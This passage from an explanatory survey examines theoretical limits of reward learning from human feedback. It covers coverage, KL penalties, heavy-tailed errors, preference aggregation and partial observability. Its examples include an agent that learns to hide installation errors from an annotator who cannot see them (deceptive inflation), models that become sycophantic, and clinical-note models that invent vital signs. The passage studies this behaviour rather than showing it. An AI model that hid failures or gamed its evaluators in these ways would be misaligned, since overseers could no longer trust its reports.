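If enough bad policies reach entirely separate situations, no data distribution can guard against all of them. With 101 such policies, the situations reached by at least one of them must make up less than 1 percent of any data set, so an allowed error of 1 percent can't rule out every bad policy.

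For training without a penalty, they also show that the safe data distributions are exactly those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The list is short when there are only three actions. If the allowed error is 1 percent of the reward range, the data rule out C only if C makes up slightly over 1 percent of the data or more, and A and B together do too. A share of one in a million is about 10,000 times too small. In realistic problems nobody can write the list down, because it depends on the true reward, which is unknown.

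These results cover the worst case, so one bad reward model is enough to make a distribution count as unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Neural networks generalize, so one that has learned to penalize harmful answers in plain English may also penalize harmful answers that contain emojis. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. How well a reward model judges unfamiliar outputs has to be tested, because training error alone doesn't establish it.

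### A limit on every learner

A learner might try to avoid these failures by using the data differently, or by never estimating a reward at all. Lee and colleagues prove that no method can escape the square root in the worst case. Their learner has a finite set F of candidate reward functions, and even the best of them has a mean squared error of b. They construct problems with two actions per situation in which, for any learner, some true reward gives an expected regret of at least

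(1/48) × [√(K b) + R √(K log₂|F| / N)],

where |F| is the number of candidates, N the number of observations and R the largest possible reward. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but the first doesn't. Up to constants, both terms match what the pessimistic learner achieves with a limited number of answers per prompt.

The theorem shows how the worst-case regret scales, but the regret it guarantees is small. It applies only when b is at most R²/(32K), which keeps the first term below 0.4 percent of R. The number of situations in the construction also grows with the sample size, so the theorem doesn't rule out that more data would eventually help in a fixed problem.

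### Errors that more labels do not remove

Here b comes from a set of candidate rewards that is too narrow, but a wrong human model also leaves an error that more data can't reduce. The mean squared error is then roughly b + v/n, where n is the number of labels and v depends on how noisy they are. If K is 100, b is 0.01 and v is 1, the square-root bound falls from 1.41 with 100 labels to 1.005 with 10,000, and it stays above 1 however many labels are added.

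This can cause regret even with excellent coverage. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the learner mistakes a difference between situations for a difference between actions. The same numbers apply to a case where two people rate two kinds of answer. The first kind has a true value of 0.125 and the second 0, but one rater is generous and adds 0.75 to every rating. Three-quarters of the answers the generous rater sees are of the second kind, and three-quarters of those the strict rater sees are of the first. The better kind therefore gets an average rating of 0.31, and the worse kind gets 0.56.

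A learner that uses these averages without correcting them picks the worse kind and has a regret of 0.125. More ratings only make it more confident in that choice. Each kind makes up half the data, so the mistake isn't due to either kind being rare. Comparing only ratings from the same person would cancel the generosity and rank the two kinds correctly.

Within-person comparisons can't fix an error that people make about the answers themselves. Suppose annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one in 70 percent of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model then scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher, since log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. This score difference matches the annotators' 70 percent preference rate, so a test on fresh comparisons from the same people wouldn't reveal the error.

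An engineer can find poor coverage by counting how often each kind of output occurs. Errors in the human model may be largest where people judge worst, and finding those places requires a more reliable source, such as an expert who can check the answers.

### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(inferred reward/w), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A rare action therefore needs a much higher inferred reward than a common one to become as likely.

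Suppose the starting policy in the three-action problem takes each action as often as it appears in the training data. Always taking C has a KL divergence from this policy of log(1,000,000) = 13.8, compared with log 2 = 0.7 for always taking A. C's inferred reward is only 0.1 higher than A's, so C becomes more likely than A only when w is below 0.1/13.1, or about 0.008.

| Penalty weight | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | True return |
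|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.0004% | 0.97 |
| 0.025 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 99.9% | −9.99 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy first improves because A replaces B, then becomes disastrous because C replaces A. The average inferred reward rises throughout, so the learner cannot detect the failure from its own score.

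A penalty can also replace the square-root bound with a better one. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, score each policy by its true reward minus its KL penalty. They prove that the trained policy falls short of the best possible score by at most

(K / 2w) × V,

where V is the variance of the reward error over the labelled data. K is now the largest factor by which the trained policy, the ideal one or any policy on the path between them overuses an output compared with those data.

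If K stays the same, halving V halves this bound, whereas halving m reduces the square-root bound by only 29 percent. This is because a penalized policy changes gradually. A small reward error shifts the probabilities a little, and each shift causes little loss, so the loss is roughly proportional to the error squared. The bound for the harmful reward is 0.00007 with w = 1, but about 12,000 with w = 0.005. The second bound is useless because the largest possible loss of true reward is 11.

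Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner that keeps trying actions and observing rewards, so it can improve its own coverage. They assume that some candidate reward function is within ζ of the truth for every situation and action. Their bound on the penalized loss includes a term proportional to ζ²/w in every round, and this term doesn't shrink as the learner continues. Here too, more experience reduces the sampling error but not the misspecification.

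Both bounds compare the learner with the best penalized policy, which may be far from the best policy overall. A very strong penalty makes the learner's loss relative to the best penalized policy small by keeping every policy close to the starting one.

The protection also depends on how much the learner overrates rare actions. In the table, a weight of 0.025 works well. But if the inferred reward for C were 1.33 instead of 1.1, C would become the most likely action at that weight, even though the mean squared error would rise only from 0.000123 to 0.000128.

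Fluri and colleagues show that this weakness is general. If the learned reward is accurate enough on data that cover everything, penalized training produces a policy with less regret than the starting one, unless the starting policy was already optimal for the penalized true reward. But for any fixed penalty weight and allowed error, the data are unsafe if the worst policy's actions are rare enough in them. They prove a similar result for standard RLHF with a KL penalty, where the starting policy generates the answers that annotators compare. If every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, a reward model can predict human preferences almost perfectly and still lead to high regret.

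### Heavy-tailed errors

In these examples, a stronger penalty would still have kept the learner away from C. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where even a tiny KL divergence allows an enormous inferred reward with no real improvement. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

In this analysis, the inferred reward is the true reward plus an error, and the question is how often the starting policy produces extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Extreme values are then rare, but common enough for a policy to exploit while staying close to the starting policy.

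Suppose the starting policy produces an inferred reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could copy it almost exactly, but produce inferred rewards above 1,000 once in 1,000 times instead of once in a billion. This raises the average inferred reward by more than 1, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.013. Producing inferred rewards above a million once in a million times gives at least the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003. If this probability were exp(−t) instead, each of these changes would have a divergence of about 1.

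Kwa and colleagues prove that when the inferred reward has a heavy tail, some policy achieves any desired inferred reward within any desired limit on KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward has a light tail, the extreme scores must come from errors in the inferred reward. In that case, as the KL divergence approaches zero, the policy's true return approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's.

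They find the same pattern when a system keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. In the example of the 1,000 answers, where the errors were independent and normal, half of a top score was true reward. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the true rewards, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and the average true reward falls back to what it was with no threshold.

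Light-tailed errors are harmless in this sense if they are independent of the true reward. The penalized policy multiplies each output's probability by exp((true reward + error)/w), which is exp(true reward/w) times exp(error/w). Under independence, exp(error/w) has the same average at every level of true reward, so the true reward improves exactly as it would have without errors. The tail has to be light because this average must be finite.

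Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it probably fails in practice. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The learner measures it perfectly when it is above 1 or below −1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 in between. The noise has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true reward. But when the threshold for measured reward is high, nearly all the selected outputs have a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward of the selected outputs tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It should tend to 1, because outputs with a true reward just below 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. In either case, the average stops improving while far better outputs are available.

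A similar problem arises when the human model is least accurate for one kind of output. If annotators judge plain good answers accurately but impressive-looking mediocre ones unreliably, strong optimization will favour the mediocre ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by running two open models on random text and one of them on replies from a Llama chatbot. The scores looked mostly normally distributed, though one sample of random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. Using the best result once in 100 times would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13, so it would not be worth exploiting under a KL penalty. This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although a more powerful search might find worse cases.

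The proof also shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm and on how developers set the penalty. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error where real outcomes are extreme. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both were past the limit.

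Later theory has not closed this gap in general. Hong, Wang and colleagues assume an error limit that holds everywhere and leave heavy-tailed errors for future work.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues instead try to correct the scores of overrated outputs before training begins. They consider a developer who has a cheap automatic judge and can afford a small number of reliable labels. Developers often label typical outputs of the current model, but these rarely include the ones the judge overrates.

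Their method, envelope sampling, starts with every reward function reasonably close to the judge's. For each output, it computes the highest probability the output could have after training on any of those rewards, and it selects outputs for labelling in proportion to these maximums. They prove that this minimizes the worst-case coverage coefficient. If each of the three actions could become dominant under some plausible reward, each would receive about a third of the labels. The same mean squared error of 0.000123 would then guarantee a regret below 0.03 instead of 11.1.

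The researchers tested this with a language model that answers trivia questions after a user has suggested a wrong answer. The model repeated the user's mistake 3.1 percent of the time. Training it against a judge that rewarded agreement would raise this rate to 37.7 percent, which they could calculate exactly because they allowed only two answers per question. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's typical answers left the rate above 33 percent. Using 256 labels from envelope sampling instead lowered it to 2.1 percent.

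In another test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge gave higher scores to notes with more complete records. The untrained model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6 percent of its notes. After the researchers corrected the judge using eight typical notes and trained the model against it, the figure was 19.8 percent. When they used eight notes from envelope sampling for the correction instead, the figure was 1.0 percent. A stronger language model, not physicians, supplied the reference ratings, so this test is less conclusive than the trivia one.

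Both tests assume the new labels are correct, so they show that better coverage can fix a faulty judge when someone can recognize its mistakes. If the labels came from the annotators who prefer confident wrong answers, envelope sampling would collect more of their judgments on those answers, and the corrected reward would still rate those answers too highly.

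## What theory says about human feedback that breaks the preference model

Even unlimited labels on every possible answer can lead to a bad policy if annotators don't choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The model describes one person with one reward function who sees everything that matters about the options. In practice, developers pool the choices of many people who disagree, who may see only part of what a system did, and whose standards may drift. Theorists have studied how much harm each departure can do.

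### Many people treated as one

Suppose 60 percent of people gain 2 from answer X compared with answer Y, and the other 40 percent lose 10. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model for their own reward. They therefore prefer X with probability σ(2) or σ(−10), where σ is the logistic function. Over the whole population, X wins with probability

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.528,

or about 53 percent. A developer who fits a single reward to these comparisons infers that X is better by log(0.528/0.472), or about 0.11. But its average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8. If the true reward is the average over people, a policy that always gives X has a regret of 2.8, the largest possible here.

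A KL penalty limits the damage because the inferred advantage is small. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1. Training then raises the probability of X only to 76 percent, which increases the regret from 1.4 to 2.1.

The size of the minority's loss barely affects the fit, because someone who loses 10 from X already picks Y almost every time. If each person in the minority lost 100 instead, X would still win 53 percent of comparisons, but the regret would be 38.8.

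More comparisons of the same kind can't fix this, because X would win just as often if everyone gained 0.114 from it, and X would then be the right choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that whenever the curve from reward to preference isn't a straight line, populations with different average rewards can produce identical win rates.

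Asking each person the same question twice could distinguish these two populations. If every answer is a fresh draw from the person's own probabilities, people in the divided population give the same answer both times in 87 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent in the population where everyone gains 0.114. Halpern and colleagues report theorems showing that two comparisons per person reveal the full mix of preferences under some structural conditions. But the learner has to track who gave which answers, and standard RLHF discards that information. The repeated-question test would also fail if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

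### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted reward follows a voting rule. Suppose the developer gives each answer its own score r and draws both members of each pair independently from the same set of answers. At the best fit, no small change to a single score improves the predictions, which requires that

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z)

for every answer y, where both averages run over randomly drawn rivals z. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the share of comparisons that it wins against a random rival. The left-hand side is a function of r(y) alone, the same function for every answer, and it increases with r(y). The fitted reward therefore ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

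Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, apply this result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little time but may deprive a few of the chance to go to college.

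They also show that if people always pick the answer they prefer, the Borda count in effect averages an answer's percentile in each person's own ranking, rather than its reward. An answer that someone likes slightly more than every alternative therefore counts as much as one they like far more than every alternative.

An answer's percentile depends on which other answers are in the set. Suppose everyone always picks the answer they prefer, and the set contains X, Y and a copy of Y with a typo. Sixty percent of people prefer X to Y and rank the copy last. The other 40 percent rank Y first, the copy second and X last. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons. Y wins 40 percent against X and 100 percent against the copy, for an average of 70 percent. Y now gets the highest reward, although most people still prefer X to Y.

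Adding the flawed copy reduces the regret from 2.8 to 0 in this case, but adding a flawed copy of X would have increased X's lead. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies may affect the reward for reasons unrelated to human preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though it works only as well as the developer's measure of which answers are close.

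Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the average if people's departures from the average reward are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary random mistakes might meet this condition. The Pell Grant example violates it, because opinions vary much more about the grant than about most other advice. Even if a majority favours the answer with the higher average in every pair, the Borda count can still order some answers wrongly.

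Real reward models also can't score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This happens because the comparisons share weights, so fitting the others better can mean getting the unanimous one wrong.

Developers can make the problem worse by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority choice before fitting. In the two-answer example, this turns a 53 percent win rate into 100 percent. The fitted advantage of X then has no upper limit, so a KL penalty no longer reliably protects against the error.

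Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and they didn't tell the reward models which were which. They gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response in 25 percent of pairs. A model that learned distributions and scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution preferred the harmful response in 13 percent, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. This is evidence that a learner can detect some hidden disagreement, though the researchers didn't train policies on these reward models.

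### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by a ratio called distortion. It assumes that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The paper takes the worst case over populations and assumes unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 4 means the method might achieve only a quarter of the available utility.

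The benchmark is an average over people, not any one person's reward. To put the example of X and Y in these units, let β be 10. The majority gives X a utility of 0.2 and Y a utility of 0, while the minority gives X 0 and Y 1. The averages are 0.12 for X and 0.4 for Y, so choosing X instead of Y reduces average utility by a factor of 3.3.

The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. In this example, a majority member's preference of 0.2 for X raises their probability of choosing it by 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%. A minority member's preference against X is five times as strong but lowers the probability by only 50 points. Weak preferences therefore have more influence per unit of utility than strong ones.

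Let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. If U is average utility, then for any two answers

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)).

This inequality leads directly to a guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't fit a reward at all. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of every other permitted policy. It therefore wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, U*. The left-hand side of the inequality is then at least zero, so L·U ≥ ℓ·U* and the distortion is at most

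L/ℓ = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a plausible value for β is about 4.6, at which someone would prefer the worst possible answer to the best in 1 percent of comparisons. At that value, the distortion of Nash learning is at most 2.34, so it achieves at least 43 percent of the best average utility.

No method can do better in general if each person provides a single comparison. The proof uses a population in which a small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The majority gives the special answer 0 and every other answer a tiny positive utility. The group sizes are chosen so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against every other. No method can then identify the special answer from the data, although its average utility is L/ℓ times the others'.

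RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL constraint, it picks the answer with the highest Borda score, which only has to do well against a typical rival in the data, not against the best answer. The proof therefore uses the inequality twice, which gives a bound of (L/ℓ)², or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. DPO, which skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The table shows how the distortion grows when β is large.

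| Method | No KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the developer draws the two answers in a pair in a correlated way |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse by ruling out the answers that dominate the data. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, called popular, fair and niche. Almost everyone gives them utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, but one person in 5,000 gives the niche answer a utility of 1 and the other two 0. The popular answer makes up nearly all the data, so annotators almost never compare the fair and niche answers directly.

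The fair and niche answers both lose to the popular answer almost every time, but the fair answer wins 0.022 percent of these comparisons and the niche answer wins 0.025 percent, mostly because of its few enthusiasts. The fitted reward therefore ranks niche above fair. This does no harm if the policy is free to choose the popular answer. But suppose the starting policy splits its probability between fair and niche and almost never gives the popular answer. A KL constraint can then keep the policy from shifting to the popular answer while letting it choose freely between the other two. RLHF picks the niche answer, whose average utility is 0.0002, over the fair answer, whose average utility is 0.1, which is a distortion of about 500.

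With β at 4.6, the same construction gives a distortion of only about 6. The construction also requires data that look very different from the starting policy's output. Developers often collect comparisons on the starting policy's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's distortion in that case an open question. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so researchers may yet judge the standard pipeline less harshly.

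The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chat models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In the worst case, another chat model could have about β times the average utility of the top-ranked one.

All these results treat average utility as the goal, which is open to dispute. Averaging utility requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which some people would consider a virtue. If the developer's goal is to satisfy as many people as possible, choosing X over Y isn't a mistake.

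A developer who wants the average reward could ask people to rate answers on a scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting these ratings by least squares recovers that average. The result assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way and reports honestly. Annotators can also gain influence under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, so neither ratings nor comparisons are safe from manipulation.

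### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Human feedback can go wrong even without disagreement. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a single annotator with a fixed true reward who can't see everything the system did. For example, the annotator might read a log file without knowing which commands produced it. The annotator forms a belief about what happened in each of two runs, then compares the runs by their expected returns under that belief. Otherwise, the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

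Standard RLHF assumes that the annotator saw everything. Suppose that what the annotator sees is fully determined by what happened, with no randomness. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how good each run looks and trains a policy to maximize that. Let J(π) be a policy's true return and J_obs(π) its apparent return, both averaged over runs. For each run, the annotator's estimate may be too high or too low. If E⁺(π) is the average overestimate and E⁻(π) the average underestimate, then

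J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best, π_obs, with the truly best policy, π*. They define two failures, neither of which requires an intention to mislead. π_obs shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimate than π* and looks better. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimate than π* but a lower true return, which means that it gives up too much true return to make its work visible.

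They prove that whenever the two policies really differ, in the sense that neither is optimal by the other's standard, π_obs must show at least one of these faults. The equation above explains why. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must go up. Either E⁺ rises, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ falls, which is overjustification. The same equation also limits the regret:

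J(π*) − J(π_obs) ≤ [E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)].

The benchmark here is the annotator's own true return, as they would judge it if they could see everything.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software. It can install normally and log any errors, install with a setting that hides errors, or skip the installation. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a logged failure −2, a hidden failure −3 (because it is harder to repair), and skipping 0. Successes always show up in the log. If the log is empty, the annotator assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to a skipped installation, and therefore values the empty log at −3p.

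| | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, p = 0.5 | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 2 | 2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.25 | −2.1 | −1.83 |
| Skip | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −2.7 |

With a 50 percent chance of success and p = 0.5, hiding errors looks best, and this deceptive inflation produces a regret of 0.5. A more suspicious annotator, with p above two thirds, would prevent it because logging errors would then look better. In simulations of their own version of this problem, Lang and colleagues found that the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted.

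But suspicion causes a different problem when installations rarely succeed. With a 10 percent chance of success and p = 0.9, the best choice is to skip, but the annotator would take the empty log as a sign of a hidden failure. The trained agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the errors, which is overjustification and gives a regret of 1.2. No other value of p would lead the agent to skip, because hiding errors always looks better to the annotator than skipping. A hidden failure leaves the same empty log as skipping, and a success looks like a gain.

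Another example shows a more familiar kind of overjustification. A package manager prints nothing when an installation succeeds, unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. If the annotator tends to assume that no output means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the log every time.

These failures depend on what annotators believe about the agent. If annotators knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment, apparent and true returns would have the same average, and the failures would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. They also argue that their other assumptions are optimistic, because real annotators make mistakes as well as lacking information.

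### Correcting for what the annotator missed

A learner given a correct model of the annotator's beliefs could try to account for them. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes recovers the true return of every run, up to a constant, but that it can also leave several possible return functions that no amount of feedback can narrow down. Feedback cannot distinguish two return functions that have the same average under every belief the annotator might form.

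In the first installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors. Suppose an annotator who sees a success thinks each possibility equally likely. Feedback then depends only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If both were truly worth 6, the annotator would make the same comparisons as if a success were worth 106 with errors hidden and −94 with errors logged. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would always hide errors, even with a perfect model of the annotator.

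Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small test cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. The corrected learner found the best policy in three of them. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the annotator's beliefs are tolerable. When the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to it, and a bound on regret follows. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's result for discounting, where an arbitrarily small mistake can cause a large reward error. But the constant of proportionality can be very large if the annotator's beliefs barely distinguish some returns from others. Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible run of a complex system is also impractical,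 so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that affect reward.

The learner can also lack information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that can't observe the true state, such as a user's goals or mood. It estimates the state from its observations, using a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce. It then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to comparisons of whole runs, using these estimates in place of the true states.

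An error in the learned model affects the state estimate at every step, and part of each step's error carries over to the next. If each step adds at most c and a share α carries over, the expected error after t steps is at most

c(1 + α + α² + … + α^(t−1)) = c(1 − α^t)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2c, however long the run. With α = 0.9, it can reach 10c. The theorem requires α to be below 1, where

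α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ).

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states. When κ_P is high, the starting state soon has little effect on the current one, so old mistakes fade. If κ_Φ is 0.5, the theorem applies when κ_P is 0.8, which gives α = 0.5, but not when κ_P is 0.6. More informative observations, which have a lower κ_Φ, make the condition harder to meet because the estimate reacts more strongly to each observation, so a wrong model can make it less accurate.

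In Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis, the error in the fitted reward has three parts. One comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as that number grows. Another comes from the wrong model of the world, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The third is a bias from a term they add to keep the fit stable. They compare the fitted reward with a single true reward and bound the error in the parameters, not regret. They leave the policy to future work, so a developer would still need to know how the new policy uses the features whose weights are wrong.

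### Sources that drift from an ideal judge

Feedback may also come from several slightly unreliable sources, such as annotators, experts and automated judges. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a learner can lose by trusting them. The learner improves over K episodes. In each episode, M sources each state a preference between the learner's behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy.

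In each episode, an ideal judge with one true reward would prefer the learner's behaviour with probability p*, and a source prefers it with probability p. The source's deviation in that episode is |p − p*|. Shi and colleagues assume no source's deviations add up to more than ω over all K episodes. Within that limit, the sources can deviate in any pattern, including one that depends on what the learner has done.

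The benchmark is the ideal judge's preference, which depends on one reward rather than an average over people. Regret in each episode is how far the learner's policy falls short of the highest achievable probability that the ideal judge prefers a policy to the reference. Shi and colleagues add this up over all K episodes, so their regret is a running total, unlike the regret of a single final policy. Once the judge is almost certain to prefer the learner's policy to the reference, further gains in reward barely change the regret.

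If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, their method has a regret of order

√(K/M) + ω,

apart from logarithmic factors and the number of features in the reward. The first term comes from random variation in the labels, and additional sources reduce it. The second comes from the deviations, and additional sources may not reduce it because they might all deviate in the same direction.

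A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this dependence on K, M and ω. To see why ω is unavoidable, suppose there are two actions, and the ideal judge prefers one of them to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K. If every source reports a 50 percent preference for both actions, each source's total deviation stays within the limit, but the labels contain no information about which action is better. A learner that guesses will be wrong half the time and lose ω/2 in total.

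A learner that treats the sources as unbiased can do far worse than the robust method. Shi and colleagues construct a problem where its regret is at least of order min(ω√K, K). Suppose there are 10,000 episodes and 4 sources, and ω is 50, so the sources' deviations average half a percentage point of preference probability per episode. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, the robust method's regret is about 50 + 50 = 100, while the naive learner's can reach about 5,000. The average loss per episode is then 1 percentage point for the robust method and 50 points for the naive learner.

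The naive learner goes wrong because it allows only for random noise. After enough labels, it rules out reward functions that don't fit, and the true one may be among them. It also explores optimistically, choosing the policy that would be best if every remaining uncertainty turned out favourably. A biased estimate can therefore mislead it for many episodes.

The robust method gives less weight to comparisons about which the earlier data provide little information. This addresses a version of the coverage problem by reducing the damage that a few distorted labels can do where no other data contradict them.

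In the example with 10,000 episodes, raising the number of sources from 4 to 100 would reduce the first term from 50 to 10, but the total only from 100 to 60. If the environment is unknown, the bound has another term that grows with √K and doesn't shrink with more sources, because each episode still provides only one run to learn from. The developer also has to set an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee doesn't hold if that limit is too low.

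The result is most useful when deviations are small or temporary. Suppose a source has a lasting bias and prefers confident wrong answers 70 percent of the time, when the ideal judge would do so 20 percent of the time. If such comparisons come up in every episode, ω grows by 0.5 per episode and reaches 5,000 after 10,000 episodes. Even the robust method's guarantee then allows a regret of about 5,000. Shi and colleagues confirm that no method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero unless the average deviation does too.

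Genuine disagreement between people also counts as deviation. Suppose the ideal judge uses the population's average reward, which rates X 2.8 lower than Y. This judge would prefer X 6 percent of the time, while members of the 60 percent majority prefer it 88 percent of the time. The majority's deviation is 0.82 per comparison, or about 8,200 over 10,000 episodes, so the guarantee is nearly vacuous. Shi and colleagues leave populations with several legitimate objectives to future work.

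## Experiments that infer rewards from biased demonstrations

Theorems about a wrong human model mostly describe the worst case. To study the effects of ordinary biases, researchers simulate a person with a chosen reward and bias. A learner then infers the reward from the simulated person's behaviour, assuming a standard human model, and the researchers compare the inferred reward with the true one.

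Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because real people have many biases at once and their true reward can't be looked up. Experimenters who estimated that reward would need their own model of the human, and a mistake in that model would go unnoticed. In a simulation, the true reward is known exactly. But the experimenter also chooses the biases, so the results cover only those that someone has thought of and written down as a formula.

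### Biases as changes to a planning rule

A perfect planner works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this rule.

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann rationality | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
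| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Responds weakly to large amounts and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discount | Short-sightedness | Discounts too steeply, or ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
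| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities. They scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, and so measures reward error rather than regret. A learner that ignores the data has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16.

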